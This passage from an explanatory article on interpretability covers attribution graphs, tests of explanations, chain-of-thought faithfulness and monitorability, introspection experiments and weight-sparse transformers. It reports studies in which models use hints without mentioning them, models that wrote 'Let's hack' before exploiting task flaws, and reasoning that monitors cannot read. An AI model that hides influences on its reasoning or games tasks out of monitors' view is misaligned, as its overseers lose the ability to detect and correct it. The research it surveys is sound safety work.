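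The work also grows with the length of the text. With 235 active features per token, a prompt of 10 tokens has 2,350 active features and up to 2.8 million pairs of them. A text of 10,000 tokens has a million times as many pairs. Each graph also explains only one output token and treats the earlier text as fixed input, including anything the model wrote. To trace an answer back through a long chain of reasoning, a researcher would need more graphs for the tokens it depended on. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours. At one hour per graph, studying every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about half a working year.

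### Automation, and how much anyone has explained

AI agents could do much of this reading. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automated methods they tried was good enough. By late 2026, Tigges and colleagues had agents experimenting on neurons and describing them, so labelling parts now depends less on human time. Explaining whole computations is less advanced. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* presents a method for interpreting attribution graphs, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and the method doesn't yet explain where attention heads attend.

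It is also hard to tell whether an agent has discovered a circuit or remembered it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 correctly outlines the indirect-object circuit and refers to the published list of heads, but wrongly credits the list to Anthropic. Researchers still use this task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). But an agent that gives the right answer may have seen the original paper in training, so an unpublished circuit would be a better test.

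None of these studies claims to explain a particular share of a model's overall behaviour, and their percentages can't be combined into a single figure. Wang and colleagues' 87% applies to one narrow task. Lindsey and colleagues' quarter is a rough estimate of the share of prompts on which they learned something satisfying. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest to error nodes.

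The unexplained part can include what a safety researcher most wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

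## How can an explanation of a model's internals be tested?

Researchers test an explanation by predicting what else would be true of the network if the explanation were right, then checking those predictions. They have no correct answer to compare it with, because the network learned its own weights. An explanation can therefore be what *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls a "just-so" story, which sounds plausible but has nothing to do with the model's internal workings. Several popular tests are also easier to pass than they look.

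### Four standards

Suppose a network contains all four neurons from the two "exclusive or" networks in the first section. It computes (A − 2B + C + D) / 2 and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25. A researcher claims that A and B produce the network's answer. There are four standards for judging this claim, and the first three come from Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit.

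- Faithfulness: the named parts should reproduce the network's behaviour by themselves. With C and D switched off, the result is 0.5 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so all four answers are still right.
- Completeness: the explanation should include everything the network uses. With A and B switched off, C and D also give four right answers, so the claim is incomplete.
- Minimality: the explanation should include nothing superfluous. Adding a fifth neuron with an output weight of zero would break this rule.
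- Prediction of interventions: if B cancels the count when both inputs are on, switching B off should make the network wrongly answer "yes" to two ones. It does, because the result rises from 0 to 1.

Completeness and minimality can conflict. The complete circuit here has four neurons, but the network still works if either pair is removed. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a part as necessary if removing it changes the network's performance after certain other parts have been removed. C passes this test because the network depends on it once A and B are gone.

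Lamsiyah and colleagues use "faithful" in a stricter sense, only for explanations that identify computations the original model uses. This is harder to show than that an explanation matches the model's answers.

### Labels that depend on the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried to label neurons in BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, using the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

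The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. This is not good evidence that the neurons had meanings, because each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Directions chosen at random also had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same as single neurons.

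Similar sentences have similar vectors in BERT, so the sentences whose vectors extend furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the group that extends furthest in a given direction differs from one collection to the next.

The "neurons" in this study were the 768 entries of BERT's final vector for each sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP. The residual stream has no natural coordinates, so it isn't surprising that these entries were no more meaningful than random directions. The study is only indirect evidence about MLP neurons, but its advice to test a label on several kinds of text applies to them too.

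### The random-network baseline

If a method finds equally good explanations in a network that has learned nothing, its scores are weak evidence of what a trained network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders for this problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

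A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether the feature fired on the highlighted tokens in a text. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance.

A random network can have readable features because it still gives the token "stop" the same embedding every time, and random layers alter that vector without erasing it. A dictionary can find the resulting direction, and the description "fires on *stop*" fits it well. Features in the random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

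The dictionaries therefore did find something different in trained models, but the score did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with such a null model, in which the effect of interest should be absent. If a method scored 0.80 on a trained model and 0.78 on a random one, the 0.80 would be poor evidence that the method had found learned concepts.

### A patch that works by another route

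A successful patch can point to the wrong mechanism, even though interventions seem safer than labels because they change the model's behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this. Its smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x.

For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Replacing the third with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. But patching only along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs but has no connection to the output, while the second has a connection but is always zero without patching. This patch uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which changes the output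 through a route the network never normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which relies on gradient descent, to look for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched the residual stream and an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to matter little.

| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
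|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part later layers don't use directly | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the preference for the right name, which casts doubt on the MLP direction's apparent usefulness. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect on the layer's output, also eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. The MLP has plenty of room for disconnected parts because its 3,072 neurons write only 768 numbers to the stream, which leaves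 at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which they helped develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry. They also argue that the check can reject good explanations. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction in the three-unit network, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

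That result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. But the misleading direction would also pass the check with rescaling, so this tiny network can't show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 experiment. They would treat a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely get much higher rates, including about 85% in one. Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components that each halved the difference could together change the answer.

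The route a patch uses may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model. But an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour must describe a route that is active without the patch, and the whole-layer result is good evidence that this one is not. Anyone who searches for a direction by optimising its effect should therefore also patch the whole component.

### Many explanations for one network

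Even without misleading patches, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They used MLPs small enough to search exhaustively.

One network computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers tested every circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations, and found about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

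They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. An algorithm passed the test if swapping in a value from another input had the same effect on it as on the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of neurons to steps.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks didn't reduce it noticeably further. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

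In the network with A, B, C and D, for example, keeping A and B suggests that the network counts its inputs, while keeping C and D suggests that it compares them. Both circuits are faithful on the four inputs, but neither is complete. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from tests that don't require completeness. They suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out a component.

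Their experiments also use only tiny networks and algorithms made of logic gates, so the counts don't apply to language models. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they couldn't search the earlier layers. No one has proved that the problem persists in large transformers, though there is no good reason to assume that it disappears.

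Models that behave alike may not share a mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could carry the answer from one indirect-object prompt to another. The set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. With a stricter threshold for success, some of the five needed three heads. A researcher therefore has to retest a circuit in each new model and report the threshold along with the circuit's size.

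### Any algorithm for almost any network

The swapping test needs an alignment map, a rule that matches parts of an activation to steps of the algorithm. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, which may miss information that isn't stored linearly. A more flexible map could capture that information, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it.

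The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because each activation comes from only one input, an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input, look up what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network produce that output. The network's output then matches the algorithm's perfectly, but only because the map already contained the answer.

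Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily gradient descent finds such maps, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. So the last assumption isn't always needed in practice. With a linear map, the swaps' success rate roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's ability to do the task during training.

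The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test names had not appeared during training. This matters because the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial result, but is justified only if there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly. Even a linear map sometimes succeeded more often than the model did, so part of its success may have come from the map rather than the model.

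### Harder tests and narrower aims

A test on held-out interventions would have exposed the problem with the flexible map, because the map failed on new names. A comparison with null models would have too, because the map worked in random networks, which have no learned algorithm to find. For edits to features, Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing an edit with another of the same size, using values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on behaviour that shouldn't change.

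Stating a prediction in advance makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the result. In one study, He and colleagues registered claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted how many interventions each test would need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims with a controlled error rate, and 89% of the tests stayed within the predicted range. Tests need more interventions when a set of heads succeeds only slightly more often than the threshold, and halving that gap roughly quadruples the number needed. The claims were also narrow, since confirming that two heads can carry an answer doesn't explain how the model worked it out.

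A researcher can test a method by building a known mechanism into a network and checking whether the method finds it, as one can with the four neurons here. Some audits, cited by He and colleagues, missed planted mechanisms, and Makelov and colleagues mention a circuit that other researchers had built into a trained model to fool interpretability methods. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour, because mechanisms that arise in training may be messier than planted ones.

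A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only needs to be good enough for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, having several explanations is harmless if each one lets the user predict or control what they care about.

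This is reasonable as long as the purpose is specific enough to test. The explanation that A and B compute the answer is good enough for predicting the four-neuron network's answers to zeros and ones. But it would mislead someone who wanted to remove the network's ability to compute "exclusive or", because C and D would still give the right answers after they deleted A and B.

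## Does a model's own account show how it reached its answer?

A model's own account can show part of how it reached its answer, but it often leaves out factors that affected it. An account written before the answer is better evidence than one written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. Asking a model is much quicker than reading an attribution graph, so researchers have tried to find out how far they can trust each kind of account.

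### Explanations and reasoning text

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24, the model answers "408", and the user then asks how it got there. When the model writes its explanation, it can still use the keys and values stored from its earlier computation, but it has also learned from many written explanations of multiplication. It may therefore describe the method taught in schools, whether or not its layers used that method. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds doesn't match the parallel paths that researchers traced.

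A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. A reasoning model asked for 17 × 24 might write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", and then "408". These written steps are part of the computation, because each token becomes part of the model's input and attention heads can retrieve the 340 when the model works out the sum. If someone changed the 340 to 350, the model might well answer 418.

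The written steps are only part of how the model reached its answer. They don't show how the layers produced 340, or why the model split 24 into 20 and 4. If the prompt had included a professor's opinion that the answer was 408, this could have influenced the model without changing the three steps it wrote.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

The best-known test of faithfulness, meaning whether the text reports what influenced the answer, uses this kind of hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, such as a suggested answer or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates of acknowledgment as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

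Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included a hint. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets much less information.

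These percentages also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. For example, a model might write "the user suggests B, but I'll check" and then choose B for reasons it seems to have found independently. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Training can make a model's account of how it reached an answer less reliable. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic with ordinary reinforcement learning and hints in its prompts. The model increasingly followed the hints, even when they were wrong, but rarely mentioned them. Changes to the training method made it mention them much more often.

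### Does leaving out a hint make the text unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. A transformer does many things in parallel, and no short piece of text can list them all. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed these tests passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers allowed more computation for generating text, models mentioned the hint more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

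They also found that a hint can affect the answer by changing the model's written reasoning, even when that reasoning doesn't mention the hint. A hint towards B might lead a model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to choose B. The arguments do contribute to the answer, but someone who reads them would still be wrong about why the model argued for B, which is often what the reader wants to know.

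Using an easy hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write about it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) therefore compared simple hints with complex ones, which a model has to work out before it can use them. For each of 11 models, the study measured how often the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint.

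With simple hints, the difference was positive for all 11 models, though it varied more than tenfold. With complex hints, it was small for every model except Qwen3.5-122B, where it was 17 points. This is encouraging for monitoring models, since it suggests that they mostly leave out influences that take little reasoning to use.

### Why hard problems need written steps

The structure of a transformer gives a reason to expect this pattern. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can return from a late layer to an early one only through a written token. To do a calculation with more successive steps than its layers can perform, a model must therefore write some intermediate results in the text.

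*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a problem that is hard to do in parallel. In one version, an object starts in one of 60 orientations, and the model has to say which orientation it ends up in after a series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

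Small models could also follow some rotations without writing anything, if their training had supplied the correct orientation after each one. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. So depth limits how many steps a model can carry out without writing, but that limit can be many times the number of layers.

Larger models also needed their written reasoning. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations when it could reason in writing, and at most 3% when it couldn't. On mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the AIME competition, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

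The mathematics results are weaker evidence than they seem, because erasing the reasoning usually also erases a written answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME, the model got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. Shuffling the sentences made little difference, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. These tests show that the answer comes from the text, but not that each earlier sentence describes a step the model needed.

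The structural argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in their normal sense because they learned from human writing, but the architecture doesn't require this.

### How much can a model work out silently?

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest series of operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and adding four numbers counts as two because two pairs can be added at the same time and then combined. For Gemma 3 27B, the longest series is at most 11,662 operations.

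This is an upper limit, and a single step of what people call reasoning may take many such operations. The limit hardly depends on the length of the text, since doubling the length adds only 20 operations. In recurrent networks, the limit grows in proportion to the length, so they could do much more reasoning that nobody can read.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and the human time for problems that models could solve at this rate had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, so the exact figure is uncertain.

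Meaningless filler tokens can also improve a model's accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that they raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. This is compatible with the structural argument, because filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel but can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. It does mean that a model can do more reasoning than its text contains.

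### Monitoring the text

A chain of thought can be useful for safety without being a complete account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, the extent to which a human or automated reader can detect the behaviour that matters from the text. For example, if a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, a monitor could catch this even when the text leaves out what led the agent to that plan.

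Reading a model's written reasoning has exposed misbehavior in practice. Korbak and colleagues describe models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. They distinguish between tasks where a model needs to write its reasoning down and tasks where it merely tends to. They think many of the most severe harms would require long planning, and so would need written reasoning, but acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Text that looks harmless is therefore weaker evidence than text that reveals a harmful plan.

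Monitorability can also decline as developers change their models. Training that rewards only correct answers may let a model's written reasoning drift from ordinary language, and training that reasoning to look acceptable may make it less informative. According to The Stack, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models.

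Changes to the architecture could weaken the structural argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped layers, which process the same information repeatedly before the model writes a token. The safety experts it interviewed didn't necessarily blame the loops for making Astra harder to monitor. They were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

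### Can models detect their own activations?

Even if a model's explanations are often wrong, it might have some access to its internal state. Conversation alone can't show whether it does, because the model was trained on many human descriptions of inner experience and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal state and checked whether the model's report changed with it, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

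He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread", and subtracted their average for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

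Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. With "ocean" injected, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

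On these figures, a yes would be much more informative than a no. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. If 50 of 100 trials have an injection, all 10 of its yes answers will be right, but 40 of its 90 no answers will be wrong.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. If he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model was evidently using its earlier activations to judge what it had meant to say, so changing them led it to claim his word as its own.

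### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Both models detected injections far more often than they could name them:

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
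| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the correct concept, its wrong answers would probably be related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, it seems to have detected something unusual and then guessed.

Even the correct names may not come from introspection. Adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever it is asked. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones, which is consistent with the vector gradually pushing the model towards the word.

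The detection rates also need caution. With one choice of layer and strength, injections led Qwen to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Under the same conditions, it reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so some detection seems genuine. At many other layers, however, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

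A model may also detect more than it reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that a concept had been injected, although the logit lens showed signs of detection in its middle layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection was possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Further training can also improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in their training.

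These experiments show that not everything a model writes about its internal state is invented. But they test whether a model can detect a strong, artificial change to its activations, which is much easier than describing the steps behind an ordinary answer. A model that could name every injected concept might still give a wrong account of how it added two numbers.

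## Can transformers be built to be readable, and at what cost?

Researchers have built transformers that are easier to read than ordinary ones, but each design so far either makes only part of the computation readable or costs far more to train. These designs change the architecture or the training so that parts of the model are readable from the start, whereas the methods in the previous sections are applied to a finished model.

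### Is there a trade-off?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a more accurate model need not be harder to interpret, though many people assume it must be. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which significantly improved the predictions. She also reports that three rules based on a person's age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses over 130 factors.

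Her evidence comes mainly from data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. A language model receives only token numbers and has to learn its own features, and requiring those features to be readable might make its predictions less accurate.

Requiring a network to be readable rules out some settings of its weights, and the best loss among the remaining settings can't be lower than the best among all of them. If superposition helps a model predict, a network of the same size with one concept per neuron must leave out some concepts. In practice, a readable network may still perform as well, because training doesn't find the best possible weights and a developer can make the network larger. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 was no larger than the original and had far more readable neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only obstacle to readability.

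### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the function that MLP neurons apply to their inputs. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight within the layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

For inputs of (5, 0, 0), the first neuron gets nearly all the weight and the output is about (4.9, 0, 0). The vector (3, 3, 3) is about as long as (5, 0, 0), but each neuron gets a third of the weight, so the output is only (1, 1, 1). Spreading a concept over several neurons therefore weakens it, which favors giving it its own neuron during training.

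"Softmax Linear Units" (2022) describes an activation function designed to make a transformer's neurons easier to interpret. By itself, the new function made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, but adding an extra layer normalisation after it restored the performance. Some of the researchers rated 600 neurons from models with up to 50 billion parameters, without knowing which design each neuron came from. They quickly found an explanation for 60% of the neurons in the new models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones.

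The extra normalisation also weakened the constraint. It turns both (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (10, 0, 10, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so it can restore a faint pattern spread over several neurons when no single neuron dominates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that many features survived as faint patterns like these and were even harder to see than before. The 60% figure doesn't count them, so it may overstate how much of the whole model became readable.

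### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

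When most weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many entries uses up scarce connections. Sparsity also gives the stream natural coordinates, because rotating the stream would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero weights.

The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual entries of other vectors) that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same accuracy in a dense model with a similar overall loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

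The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron for its keys. Its query at the last token is constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position. A positive value favours closing with a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

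This is more complete than an attribution graph, because it has no error nodes and explains why the head attends where it does.

Another circuit decides whether to close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. One attention head gives all tokens equal weight, so it computes the average number of opening brackets per token. A second head compares this average with a threshold. The mechanism should therefore fail in predictable ways, as these made-up numbers show for a threshold of 0.15:

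| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Nested (wrong) |

The real model made both kinds of mistake, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, which predicted errors on texts unlike those used to find the circuit. But the circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would have been hard to trace without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of one researcher's time.

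Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion with the units that can handle scattered weights. If the same ratio held for larger models, matching Llama 3 8B would take between 7 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations, while a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the overhead "terrible" and says the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

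The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model and "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to produce a colon instead of a new line, had a weaker effect. The edits show that the idea can work on simple tasks, but they don't show that the sparse model captures everything the dense one does.

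### Do the small circuits match the model?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some of them did on the third. However, the search could also find circuits that misrepresented the model.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule the model had no reason to learn. About 30 nodes could do this with over 95% accuracy. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes.

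In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. All the examples used to search for circuits paired a man with a woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also worked. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability of almost zero.

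Drori blames the search method and takes no position on whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also set the unused nodes to zero, which may have produced less faithful circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection, because the full model made the mistakes that the circuit predicted.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single MLP weights without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, and a language model wrote a short program to identify the tokens where this changed the predictions. The program passed if restoring the weight only at those tokens repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only at the other tokens repaired at most 25%.

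In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights could be described by a short program that passed repeated tests on new text. The figure was 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in a dense version of that second model, and 0.4% in the dense Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description that works. Even a program that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

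### Letting only a few neurons fire

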